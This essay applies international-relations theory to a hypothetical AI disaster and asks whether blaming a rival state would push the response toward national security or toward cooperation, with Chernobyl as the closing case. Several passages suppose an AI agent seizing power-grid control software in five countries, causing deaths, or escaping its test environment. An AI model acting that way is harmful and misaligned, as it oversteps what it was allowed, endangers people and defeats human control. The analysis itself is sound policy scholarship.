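# AI Shock Events: Would Blaming a Rival State Nationalize the Response?

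## What does it mean to treat an AI disaster as humanity's problem or the nation's?

An AI shock event is a sudden, widely noticed harm or near-harm involving an AI system, serious enough to make governments reconsider the danger. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction, gets into the control software of electricity companies in five countries and shuts down their grids. Hospitals run on generators for two days, and some patients die. One of the five countries is a great power, State A. Its main rival, State B, has no blackout.

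The president of State A could tell the public that software nobody controlled caused the blackout, that the same thing could happen in any country, including State B, and that no country can guard against it alone. This is a humanity-level framing, which presents a danger as a threat to all people. Or the president could blame the same blackout on an attack by State B. This is a national-security framing, which presents a danger as a threat to the nation, usually from an adversary.

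The two speeches call for different measures, though. After the first, it makes sense for A to give the agent's logs to investigators from B, agree on limits for agents near power stations, and open an incident channel, a standing line on which governments warn each other of AI incidents and explain them. After the second, A would classify the logs because they show where its grid is weak, put its forces on alert, cut off B's access to chips and models, and speed up its own military AI development. A cannot both share the logs with B and keep them secret. To "nationalize" the response here means to handle the danger as a matter of national security, not to bring anything into public ownership.

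### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In either speech, the president is doing what scholars of international relations call securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would otherwise refuse. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and its standard statement is the 1998 book by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In the 1990s other scholars wanted to extend the concept of security from armies to poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, the Copenhagen group feared that this would put the state at the centre of those fields too and allow responses outside ordinary legal limits, so it first asked how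 anything comes to count as a security issue.

Their answer rests on the philosopher John Austin's notion of a speech act, an utterance that changes something in the world instead of describing it, such as "I do" at a wedding. On this view, calling something a threat to survival is also a speech act. If people accept the claim, the issue leaves ordinary politics, where people argue over budgets and trade-offs, and different rules apply. Critical Legal Thinking contrasts terrorism with road deaths. Traffic kills many more people each year, yet governments after September 2001 used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war. The number of dead in the blackout would not be enough to predict how State A will respond.

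Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde break the process into parts, all of which are present in the grid case. The speaker, or "securitizing actor", is usually someone with authority, in this case the president. The speaker names a threat, which is a runaway agent in one speech and State B in the other. The referent object is whatever the speaker says is in danger and needs protection, such as a nation or humanity. The speaker has to convince an audience to allow exceptional measures. The threat and the referent object differ between the two speeches, and the measures change with them.

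A speech on its own is only a "securitizing move", and it fails if the audience that matters doesn't accept it. Vuori, in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), a study of how China talks about global dangers, adds that the people who give a leader moral support may differ from those who can grant the leader new powers. State A's voters might believe their leader's warnings about a runaway agent while its legislature refuses to let foreign investigators see the logs. Persuading the audience does not guarantee a good result either. Vuori's example is the United States after 2001, which persuaded allies and even competitors that terrorism threatened them all, but then met the limits of its power in Afghanistan and Iraq.

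A disaster also doesn't have to lead to securitization at all. State A could treat the blackout as an engineering failure, fine the electricity companies and require developers to report dangerous tests. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that such rules are routine for medicines and aircraft, and that governments don't need to claim survival is at stake to pass them.

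### Speaking for humanity

Most securitization happens between states. The Copenhagen School's original explanation was that states and similar groups easily cast each other as threats, while it is harder to find an audience for claims made on behalf of individuals or the whole international system. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) restates this explanation and reexamines securitization above the level of states. It uses the term macrosecuritization for this larger-scale securitization, which groups many smaller security claims under one heading.

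Buzan and Wæver proposed the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the Global War on Terror as examples of macrosecuritization. The differences among these matter for AI. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to defend a way of life that was good for everybody and saw the other camp as the threat to it. A leader can therefore claim to defend far more than the nation and still be describing an enemy. In the narrower kind of macrosecuritization that might draw A and B together, humanity is the referent object and the threat is a physical danger, such as nuclear war or a pandemic.

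Vuori gives reasons why this narrower kind has less force than a national emergency. Most states have written emergency powers into law, so A's president can sign an order on the night of the blackout and officials will act on it. Nobody holds a comparable power on behalf of humanity, and an international body that declares a climate emergency is mainly acknowledging that the threat is serious. A state can also meet many national threats alone or with its allies, whereas a global threat requires help from governments that may not want to cooperate. The president's second speech has to persuade only people in State A, but the first also has to persuade the government of State B, whose leaders will ask what A stands to gain.

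The speaker does not have to be a state. Dalaqua, writing on the campaign for a Nuclear Weapons Convention after the Cold War, treats the activists themselves as the securitizing actors, who argued that only disarmament under such a treaty could protect humankind. Prestige may not be enough to win the audience, however. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a researcher's summary of a 2026 journal article on the atomic bomb, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. (Nathan Sears, a scholar of existential threats, blamed great-power rivalry for failures of this kind.)

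### Three kinds of shock, four questions of attribution

What a president can plausibly say depends partly on what investigators know about the cause. State A may trace the blackout to a rival's system, concluding that the agent came from a company, institute or agency in State B. The blackout may be a laboratory accident, meaning that a developer's system caused harm that neither the developer nor its government intended, as when an agent escapes its test environment. A real incident in July 2026 began with an OpenAI experiment to evaluate two new models, and Politis' *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* treats it as a matter for security policy. Or the blackout may remain an unattributed incident, with no agreed answer to at least one important question about its origin.

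These kinds can overlap. If the agent escaped from a laboratory in State B, the blackout is an accident caused by a rival's system, and A's president can stress either the accident or the rival, depending on which is more useful at the time. There can be strong evidence that B's system caused the blackout and no evidence that B intended it.

Attribution means answering four questions: which system caused the event, who ran it, on whose orders, and with what intent. Investigators can answer any one of these without knowing the answers to the rest.

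If engineers find the agent's model files on an electricity company's server and match them to a model that a firm in State B published for anyone to download, they know which system it was but still little about who ran it. Payment records might instead lead to a contractor in B that rented the servers, while the agent's files are gone and nobody can establish which model it used. Even then, the contractor may have worked for B's intelligence service, for a criminal client or for itself. A leaked document might prove that the intelligence service told the contractor to map A's grid, which is ordinary spying, without showing whether anyone wanted to cause a blackout. Unsigned instructions to keep the power off until the hospitals fail would show that somebody meant to do harm without identifying who it was.

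Investigators who know who ordered a missile launch can usually infer much of what that person wanted. This is harder with an AI agent, because an agent that works out its own steps can cause damage that none of the people behind it intended. Even firm proof of who operated the agent may therefore not prove that the damage was an attack. A government under pressure to name a culprit may have answered only the first question but speak as though it had answered all four.

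### How to tell which framing a government has adopted

Governments rarely announce that they have chosen a framing, so an observer has to infer it. Four sorts of evidence help. The grid case would produce something like this:

| Evidence | Humanity-level framing | National-security framing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | "All countries", "humanity", loss of control | "Attack", "adversary", the name of State B |
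| Institutions in charge | Energy regulators, scientific bodies, diplomats | Defence ministry, intelligence services |
| Measures | Shared logs, common limits on agents, inspections on both sides | Classified logs, export bans, retaliation, a faster military programme |
| The rival | A partner in the inquiry | The source of the danger |

Language is the easiest evidence to collect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts about AI, from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found large differences between them. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the coded material was about militarization and 3.34% about regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times, whereas statements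 by scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety referred to humanity and to states in the plural. But the sample is small, and a national security commission could be expected to write about adversaries.

Governments can also mean different things by the same word. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms cluster around "safety" in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The closest was "health" in the European Union, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China, where a single word, *anquan*, covers both safety and security. If Washington and Beijing each called for AI safety after a blackout, they could be asking for quite different things. A joint statement that uses this shared language is therefore weak evidence that governments see the disaster as humanity's problem.

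The government's choice of institution to handle the disaster is stronger evidence of how it sees the problem, because each institution tends to see the problem it was set up to handle. In the documents that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read, security and defence bodies tended to describe threats, name an opponent and argue for exceptional action, while executive departments more often wrote about risks to be managed through precaution and regulation. They note that the change of administration may explain part of this difference. The measures a government takes are better evidence still, because they require it to give something up. A government that talks about humanity but classifies the logs has put national concerns first.

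How a text portrays the rival is probably the best single test of whether its framing is national, because looking at the referent object alone would miss some cases. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* treats the "free world" as the thing to protect, which is much larger than a nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still class it as national securitization because it presents the United States as the free world's representative and China as a threat to it.

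A government can treat an AI disaster as both humanity's problem and the nation's. State A could use an incident channel to B and restrict chip exports to B on the same day. A measure adopted for one reason can also serve the other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine the United States forcing AI companies to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained system, so that China cannot copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the same protections would keep the weights from terrorists, which benefits everyone. They also note that states first gave up biological weapons programmes on grounds of national security and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. Against these examples, they raise the danger that a state would bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead. In their account, how a government defines the threat and which protections it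 chooses matter more than whose survival it invokes. The four sorts of evidence therefore need to be read separately, and a mixed result is itself a finding.

### Whose humanity?

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that framing a threat as humanity's problem is more benign than framing it as a nation's. They respond to a proposal by Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, for a security policy that would take humankind as its referent object and focus mainly on human-made threats that could end civilisation. Hobson and Corry welcome the attempt to think the matter through, but they worry about what the word "security" brings with it.

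Hobson and Corry first question the word "humanity", which sounds like a single party with a single interest. People differ enormously in how much they contribute to extreme risks and how much they suffer from them, and somebody has to decide what humanity needs. Their second concern is the shift from threats to risks. A threat is specific and may pass, whereas a risk is a condition under which harm might one day occur, so emergency measures against risks can continue indefinitely. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" as a sign that this leads to surveillance of the whole planet. Finally, security policy developed inside sovereign states, and its habits include secrecy, exceptional powers and dividing the world into us and them. Applied to the whole planet, those habits could end up serving what Hobson and Corry call "a hegemonic set of interests posing as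 humanity".

This is plausible in the grid case. State A, speaking for all mankind, proposes an emergency inspectorate with the power to enter and shut down any data centre where dangerous agents might run. A's experts define "dangerous", A's allies supply the inspectors, and A's own military laboratories are exempt. State B's leaders would see a rival extending its reach, and so might many smaller countries that have no quarrel with A. Vuori reaches a similar view from studying great powers: a state that makes a claim on behalf of humanity is also bidding for a leading position, and such claims tend to conceal who is making them.

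Defenders of existential security have an answer, since Sears counts mutual restraint and resilience among the means of protection, and mutual restraint binds the strong as well. Writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) borrows the political theorist Thomas Doyle's distinction between "security against" an adversary, which includes deterrence and military alliances, and "security with" one. Lewis-Jones wants existential security to mean "security with", and he argues that it will succeed only if states come to see it as serving their own national security, which leaves less room for one power to dictate terms in humanity's name.

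I find no guarantee in that answer, only a standard, and even sympathetic writers admit a cost.

A 2025 conference abstract, *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, accepts that establishing existential security would be expensive and carry a securitization risk of its own. State A's inspectorate would meet the standard if State B's inspectors could enter A's laboratories on the same terms as A's inspectors enter B's. A's president would have to defend that arrangement to voters who had just spent two days without electricity.

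## How can a disaster lead to cooperation, to rivalry or to neither?

Several steps have to happen between the blackout and any treaty on inspections or ban on chip exports. People have to pay attention, and somebody has to explain what happened. Officials then choose from the available measures, most of them drafted before the disaster. Finally, a person or body with enough authority has to make a decision, and that decision has to last after power is restored.

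State A has four possible outcomes. It may cooperate with State B on limits for dangerous systems. It may take a harder line against B, as the national-security framing implies it should. A's public may turn against AI itself, making the main conflict a domestic one between citizens and the industry. Or people may lose interest, and policy may stay roughly the same. These outcomes can be mixed, as framings can.

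### From the event to a decision

The standard account of how a shock becomes a policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how Washington makes health and transport policy. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three mostly separate "streams": problems that people notice; proposals that specialists work on, often for years and with no particular crisis in view; and politics, meaning elections, public mood and the strength of lobbies. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a "policy window" opens briefly and large changes become possible. Kingdon called the people who keep a proposal ready and push it through at such moments "policy entrepreneurs".

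The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a window of this kind without a disaster. Over the following year or so, thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI risk, European legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. Less happened between governments, whose 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced a non-binding declaration.

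Kingdon's account implies that a disaster may not bring rivals together, because the proposals that are ready when it happens need not be cooperative. On the morning after the blackout, State A's trade ministry already has a list of restricted chips that it can lengthen, and its armed forces have budget requests that the legislature turned down last year. A treaty that lets B's inspectors into A's laboratories still needs drafting, negotiation and ratification. Even if A's president has no preference between an export ban and a treaty, the ban can take effect much sooner.

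Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, looked more closely at the events themselves. He defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow, concentrates that harm on a place or a group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. Officials therefore have no chance to settle on a story before everyone else hears the news. Interest groups then mobilise, some to make the issue bigger and others to contain it. The grid blackout fits this definition well, but a near-accident inside a laboratory fits it poorly, because the developer learns of it first and can choose when and how to describe it.

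### How blame rallies a country

Attention by itself doesn't favour either speech that A's president could give, but the rally-round-the-flag effect favours the second. This is political scientists' term for leaders' tendency to gain support at the start of an international crisis. John Mueller's 1970 work on American presidents set the usual definition of a rally event, which must be international, involve the United States and its president directly, and be specific, dramatic and sharply focused. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. Approval can rise even when the leader fails, as John F. Kennedy's did after the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that he had authorised.

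Patriotic feeling is one explanation. Another, which Richard Brody developed, is that opposition politicians fall silent in a crisis, so the public hears little criticism. Both would help State A's president after the blackout. Ordinarily the opposition would ask why the government let agents near the controls of power stations, and why hospitals had so little protection. Once the president has accused State B, asking those questions sounds like making excuses for an enemy. A leader who failed to protect the grid therefore has a personal reason to blame the rival, whatever the evidence.

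The rally can harden A's stance toward B but doesn't guarantee it. A popular president could in principle use the extra support to make a deal with B, though having just accused B of killing hospital patients would make that politically difficult. Rallies fade, usually within months, but the budgets and laws that a legislature passes during one can remain in place. An accident in A's own laboratory would hardly fit Mueller's definition, because there would be no foreign opponent to rally against.

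Long rivalry makes people more willing to accept security claims. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on when governments come to treat commercial AI as a strategic matter, argues that broad strategic competition has this effect in one field after another, and gives American visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as an example. It adds that people who use a system every day can check a frightening claim about it against their own experience, while people without such experience offer little resistance to claims of an abstract threat. States remove this check when they move advanced work into classified programmes. If A classifies the agent's logs on the first day, few people outside the government will be able to challenge its account of who was responsible.

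### The case for cooperation

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that an AI crisis could make binding international agreements possible. They start from the premise that the main players currently have good reasons to refuse such agreements. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Middle powers such as Britain want investment, and international bodies have no power to compel anyone. Private companies hold most of the expertise and the money. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues put at less than the major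 laboratories spend in a week.

According to this argument, better summits and clearer principles won't end the deadlock if interests cause it. Governments will hold out for as long as refusing serves them better than agreeing, and only a crisis is likely to change that quickly. A crisis also shortens the time for decisions, concentrates authority in a few hands, and makes it harder for the ministries and companies that normally block a measure to keep blocking it. The opportunity is brief because attention moves on and the old interests regroup.

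Wilkinson and colleagues argue that what follows an incident depends on how leaders frame it, whether people accept the authority of those in charge, whether institutions exist that can turn a decision into action, and whether the incentives of the important players align for long enough. They therefore recommend that governments prepare now by drafting treaties for diplomats to use in a crisis, agreeing on red lines, giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, and setting up back-channels between rivals like the Cold War "red phones".

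The argument about vetoes is weak because a crisis that stops the AI industry from blocking a treaty may equally stop diplomats from blocking an export ban. Similarly, doing nothing after an attack, or what looks like one, would certainly be bad for State A, but State A could build defences and punish B instead of cooperating. Cooperation has to look better than those responses as well as better than inaction. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises often produce governance but don't reliably produce good governance, and they warn that leaders may blame the wrong party. But they treat blame mostly as a communication problem, when it could determine whether the states have an incentive to cooperate at all.

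The paper's best example of cooperation is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which wiped out more than $2 trillion in asset value. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital, and made the G20 the main forum for economic coordination. All the major economies were suffering at the same time, regulators understood how the panic spread, and the central banks and finance ministries that responded already existed. The paper concludes that comprehensive rules are most likely to follow infrastructure and economic crises that hit all the major powers alike. The grid case does not fit that description, because State B has no blackout.

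The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 looks more like an AI incident. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber crises afterwards, but little changed internationally because, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, no institution had jurisdiction. They credit the attack with helping to clarify that hospitals are off limits, but the United Nations norms they cite date from 2015, two years before WannaCry, and states only reaffirmed them later. The attack was formally attributed to a group linked to North Korea only after the event, so we cannot tell from WannaCry how governments would have behaved if they had known from the first day whom to accuse.

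### Five conditions for an agreement

A comparison of more disasters, from reactor accidents to epidemics, suggests that five conditions tend to be present when a shock leads to an international agreement. The grid blackout meets few of them.

| Condition | What it contributes | In the grid case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing institutions | Experts with the standing to call governments together and draft terms quickly | Each country has energy regulators, but no body has that standing for AI agents |
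| Clear attribution | Agreement on what caused the harm | Depends on the logs and on who may read them |
| Cross-border harm | A shared stake in prevention | Five countries lose power, State B does not |
| Political alignment | Incentives strong enough to outweigh rivalry | A and B are each other's main rivals |
| Available solutions | Measures that governments can adopt at once | Export bans are ready, joint limits on agents are not |

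Three Mile Island is an example of a disaster that did no harm across borders. In March 1979 a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and about 140,000 people left their homes, although the plant released very little radiation. Foreign governments read the American reports and changed their own training and emergency plans, but they saw no reason for a treaty. American utilities also founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators worldwide copied the model after Chernobyl. Severity alone doesn't determine how states respond. Fukushima in 2011 received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but it led only to a non-binding action plan, whereas Chernobyl led to two conventions within months.

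The "clear attribution" that helped in 1986 was certainty about which reactor had exploded. Western governments did not suspect Moscow of blowing it up on purpose. Answering the first of the four questions of attribution makes cooperation easier. But if the answer to the fourth is that somebody meant to do harm, it could destroy the political alignment that an agreement also needs.

The list is only a rough guide. Its conditions overlap (a solution is often available because an institution spent years drafting it), the cases are few, and chance political events affected all of them. Nobody can say whether four of the five conditions would be enough, or whether one matters more than the others.

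### The case for hardening

Nathan Sears, whose idea of existential security Hobson and Corry questioned, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states keep failing to act against dangers to everyone. In the abstract, reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that without a world authority, the great powers together determine whether macrosecuritization, the treatment of a danger as a threat to all humanity, succeeds. Within each power, a story about a threat to humanity competes with one about a threat to the nation. The powers can agree if the first prevails, but if the second does, each puts its own strength first because it fears the others more than the common danger.

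Sears named three influences on which story prevails: how stable the distribution of power is among states, how much sway different domestic groups have over the people a government must persuade, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. A disaster that State A blames on State B could affect all three. It suggests that B has a capability A lacks, strengthens the intelligence services and defence ministry that will explain the attack to everyone else, and confirms whatever A's leaders already suspected of B. After an accident in A's own laboratory, the same leaders might start to fear the technology instead.

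The dissertation examines three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) describes the wider puzzle of why the great powers agreed on extraordinary action against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but never did so on international control of the atom, climate change, a nuclear weapons ban, AI or biodiversity loss. Belfield doubts that biological weapons belong among the successes, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He would have included the limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which he considers an excellent example of great-power consensus.

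This theory risks being circular. If "failure" means that states did too little about a danger to humanity, researchers need to establish which story leaders believed separately from what they did. Otherwise, national framing and failure will go together by definition. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because existing rivalry may lead states to adopt the national story, rather than the other way around. Sears also wasn't writing specifically about disasters, so applying the theory to an AI shock event extends it. Of his historical cases, only the atomic one includes a great shock, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention without a biological catastrophe to prompt them.

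### Do framings follow incentives?

Critics within the AI safety community have used Sears's theory against Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and its author worries most that China or another adversary will steal the weights of an advanced model. His critics object that such writing helps to create the race it describes, because officials who believe that survival depends on staying ahead never feel that their lead is safe. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the German programme had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans feared a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. A pause or a joint project with China starts to look like surrender, and scientists who worry about safety lose their influence as the work becomes classified.

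Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that he considered a treaty and rejected it because of incentives. He argues a government that takes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) seriously enough to fear it will also see that whoever builds it first may dominate everyone else. Any agreement would be unstable because a signatory could break it and race ahead, and each would suspect the other of planning to. If that is right, a president's moving speech about humanity would not reduce the temptation to race.

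The critics answer that what a state gains from racing depends on how its rival would respond. If state B would rather bomb state A's data centres than let A win, racing is dangerous for A, and both might prefer that neither races. The critics also argue that even if a treaty would be unstable, it doesn't follow that national securitization is the best alternative, since ordinary regulation would still be available.

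The reply about incentives is right that words alone cannot hold together a deal that either side would profit from breaking. But inspections and monitoring can change what a state would gain by cheating, and leaders have to want them before anyone builds them. Framing probably matters most while leaders are still deciding whether they want them. A disaster makes the problem harder in one respect, because it also demonstrates what the technology can do. A's generals can learn from the blackout that an agent can shut down five national grids, even as A's leaders learn that such an agent is dangerous.

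In a theoretical article, the political scientist Rabitz argues that states are too uncertain about a new technology's effects, and too unequal in their capacity to use it, for robust cooperation. This obstacle shrinks as the technology matures, but by then societies have grown dependent on the technology.

The atomic bomb fits that pattern. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears, examines how states came to adopt nuclear weapons and then found them so hard to give up. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, begins with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can most easily control a technology before they know what harm it will do. By the time most people accepted that the bomb threatened humanity, armies and alliances depended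 on it. The second reason is that many people think nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, though war is far worse when deterrence fails. People alive today get most of that benefit, while later generations and other countries carry much of the risk. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that a nuclear war could well kill them, yet most do not list it among their country's biggest problems.

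The author thinks AI might follow the same pattern, with each further step in capability looking like a fair gamble. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* finds a related habit in the debates over atomic energy in the 1940s and climate change between 1987 and 1992. Policymakers in a world of sovereign states tended to "eternalize" global threats, which roughly means treating them as permanent. A shock could break that habit for a while, but its timing would matter. If the blackout happens while a handful of electricity companies are trying out agents, governments can still remove the agents. Ten years later, the companies may be unable to run the grid without them.

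### When the public turns against the technology

After a disaster, people may direct their anger at the industry instead of a foreign state. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an article from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues from the history of nuclear power that a single large AI disaster could destroy public trust and leave the United States behind its competitors. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s. By 1984, five years after Three Mile Island, nearly two-thirds opposed it. The article cites a statistical association between that accident and a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and says that countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. After Fukushima, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany closed all 17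 of its existing ones.

Those figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents alone. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before 1979, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and after Fukushima the government reversed its own recent extension of the deadline. This fits Kingdon's account, since the proposal already existed. A halt is also less likely for AI than for nuclear power, because a government can stop a reactor by refusing a building permit, whereas people can copy software and keep using it.

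Competition with a rival can also be a motive for domestic safety rules, which the dispute between cooperation and hardening leaves out. CNAS, for example, wants precautions so that the United States can stay ahead. Backlash could also restrain only one side. If A's voters force their government to switch off its agents and B's government keeps its own running, A's generals and technology companies will soon point to B as a reason to switch them on again. Whether they succeed would depend a good deal on whose system caused the blackout. Voters have a domestic target if they blame a company in their own country, but that company can present itself as part of the defence if the system came from B.

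### When little changes

Many people who doubt that disasters change policy point to COVID-19. Official counts put the death toll at more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from about 19 million to 36 million. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement that has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. If a disaster of that size changed policy so little, a two-day blackout might not change it at all.

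But the same pandemic led governments to confine whole populations to their homes and fund vaccines extraordinarily quickly. Sears took nearly the opposite lesson from it, and Belfield quotes him: "we don't need millions dead to put serious pressure on social systems". Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. COVID-19 is strong evidence that governments will take drastic measures at home during an emergency, but fairly weak evidence that they will make binding commitments to one another afterwards. It doesn't support the view that a serious AI disaster would leave every policy unchanged. Indifference is more plausible after smaller events, especially ones that a developer contains and describes in its own words, and after larger ones once a new crisis has replaced them.

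### If State B gets the blame

Suppose A's investigators announce that the agent came from State B. Kingdon's account predicts that A will use whatever policies are ready, which for now are mostly export controls, sanctions and military spending. A tested incident channel or a finished draft treaty would make cooperation more likely. The rally effect also favors rivalry, especially if the president alleges that B acted deliberately and the opposition keeps quiet. If the agent escaped from a company in B and B's government admits it, the president will find it harder to rally the country because the incident will look less like an attack.

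The reasoning of Wilkinson and colleagues suggests a poor outlook for cooperation, though they don't say so in these terms. The harm is uneven and only one side is accused, so incentives don't align as they did in 2008. They would recommend having back-channels working beforehand. On the five conditions, A gains clearer attribution but loses political alignment, and B has suffered no harm that would give it a stake in an agreement. A narrow deal on warnings might still be possible.

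Sears's theory predicts that the rivalry will harden unless leaders on both sides fear the agent more than they fear each other. Aschenbrenner's defenders would expect the race to continue whatever the president says, and would see the blackout as one more reason for it. The CNAS argument implies that A's own industry would face a weaker backlash than after a home-grown accident. Indifference also becomes less likely, because B would be under pressure to answer the accusation, which would keep the story in the news.

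Most of these accounts therefore suggest that states will harden their stance when a rival is to blame. Chernobyl doesn't fit that prediction well. Everyone knew the reactor was Soviet, but Western governments still signed two conventions with the Soviet Union by the end of 1986.

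## Why did Chernobyl and the ozone hole lead to international agreements?

The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl accident until foreigners detected it, and Western leaders loudly blamed the Soviets. Those leaders still agreed, within a month of the explosion, to start work with the Soviet government on the two conventions.

### From the explosion to the treaties

Chernobyl's Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986, 13 months after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Gorbachev later recalled a telephone call at five that morning about an accident and a fire, in which he was told that the reactor was still intact. He said the leadership did not realise until the evening that it had blown up.

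On 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant measured abnormally high radiation. Moscow acknowledged an accident only after the Swedes pressed for an answer, and still claimed the situation was under control, according to a comparison of past disasters in The Option Space, a publication on AI and geopolitics. Soviet officials kept playing down the accident for weeks. When the US embassy asked about Kiev, about 100 kilometres from the reactor, the foreign ministry replied that tourists could safely visit the city. The embassy called this "disingenuous at best" in a cable in *Gorbachev Speeches* (1986), a folder of National Security Council papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

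Gorbachev himself said nothing in public for 18 days. When he spoke on television on 14 May, he admitted how serious the accident was but also accused the United States and other Western governments of exploiting it. TIME's *Soviet Union Gorbachev Goes on the Offensive* described the speech as a "dogged effort" to strike back. The speech also contained four proposals, which the embassy listed for Washington the next day. States with nuclear power would report accidents to one another and help in responding to them. A special conference would meet in Vienna under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would get more resources and a larger role, and other United Nations bodies would do more about nuclear safety.

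The White House answered Gorbachev's speech the same day with accusations of its own, but it endorsed the same basic idea. It called his charges unfounded and blamed any inaccurate press reports on the "extreme secrecy" of the Soviet authorities (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1986). It also said that his safety proposals deserved "the most serious consideration" and that it strongly supported prompt reporting of accidents.

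On 21 May, the IAEA's board of governors decided to put government experts to work on two draft agreements (IAEA, *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection*, 1986). In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, Gorbachev (1986) explained his plan in more detail to Hans Blix, the agency's director general, and he sent a parallel letter to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher (Gorbachev, 1986). On 25 August, four months after the explosion, Soviet specialists came to Vienna and gave foreign colleagues their first full account of the accident. They mainly blamed the plant's operators, but in 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers shifted much of that blame to the reactor's design, so even this account was incomplete.

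A month after the review, 94 government delegations met in Vienna. On 26 September they adopted, without a formal vote, one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on emergency assistance. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

### Why the blame did not stop the talks

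Western governments were angry that Moscow had stayed silent about Chernobyl. The natural remedy for that complaint is a duty to report, which the accused government can accept without admitting to anything hostile. If Western governments had accused Moscow of sabotage, they would have wanted retaliation or better defences, and a reporting system would have provided neither.

The Chernobyl accident harmed the Soviet Union first, so nobody needed to argue about whether the Soviets had contaminated Sweden deliberately. By September the official Soviet toll was 31 dead, all plant workers and firemen, and the authorities had evacuated about 116,000 people from the surrounding area. But the lack of intent cannot by itself explain the treaties, because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was just as plainly unintended and no treaty followed.

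Fallout that crossed borders is the best supported explanation for why Chernobyl led to international agreements and Three Mile Island did not. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* cites the American presidential commission's finding that radiation from Three Mile Island would cause either no additional cancer deaths or too few to detect among the more than two million people within 50 miles. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and the Japanese public reacted strongly, but foreign governments had no damage of their own to complain about. After Chernobyl, West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly in contaminated food. Both were accidents, and the IAEA was available to hold talks after each. The fallout is the clearest difference between them, but two accidents are a weak basis for a general rule.

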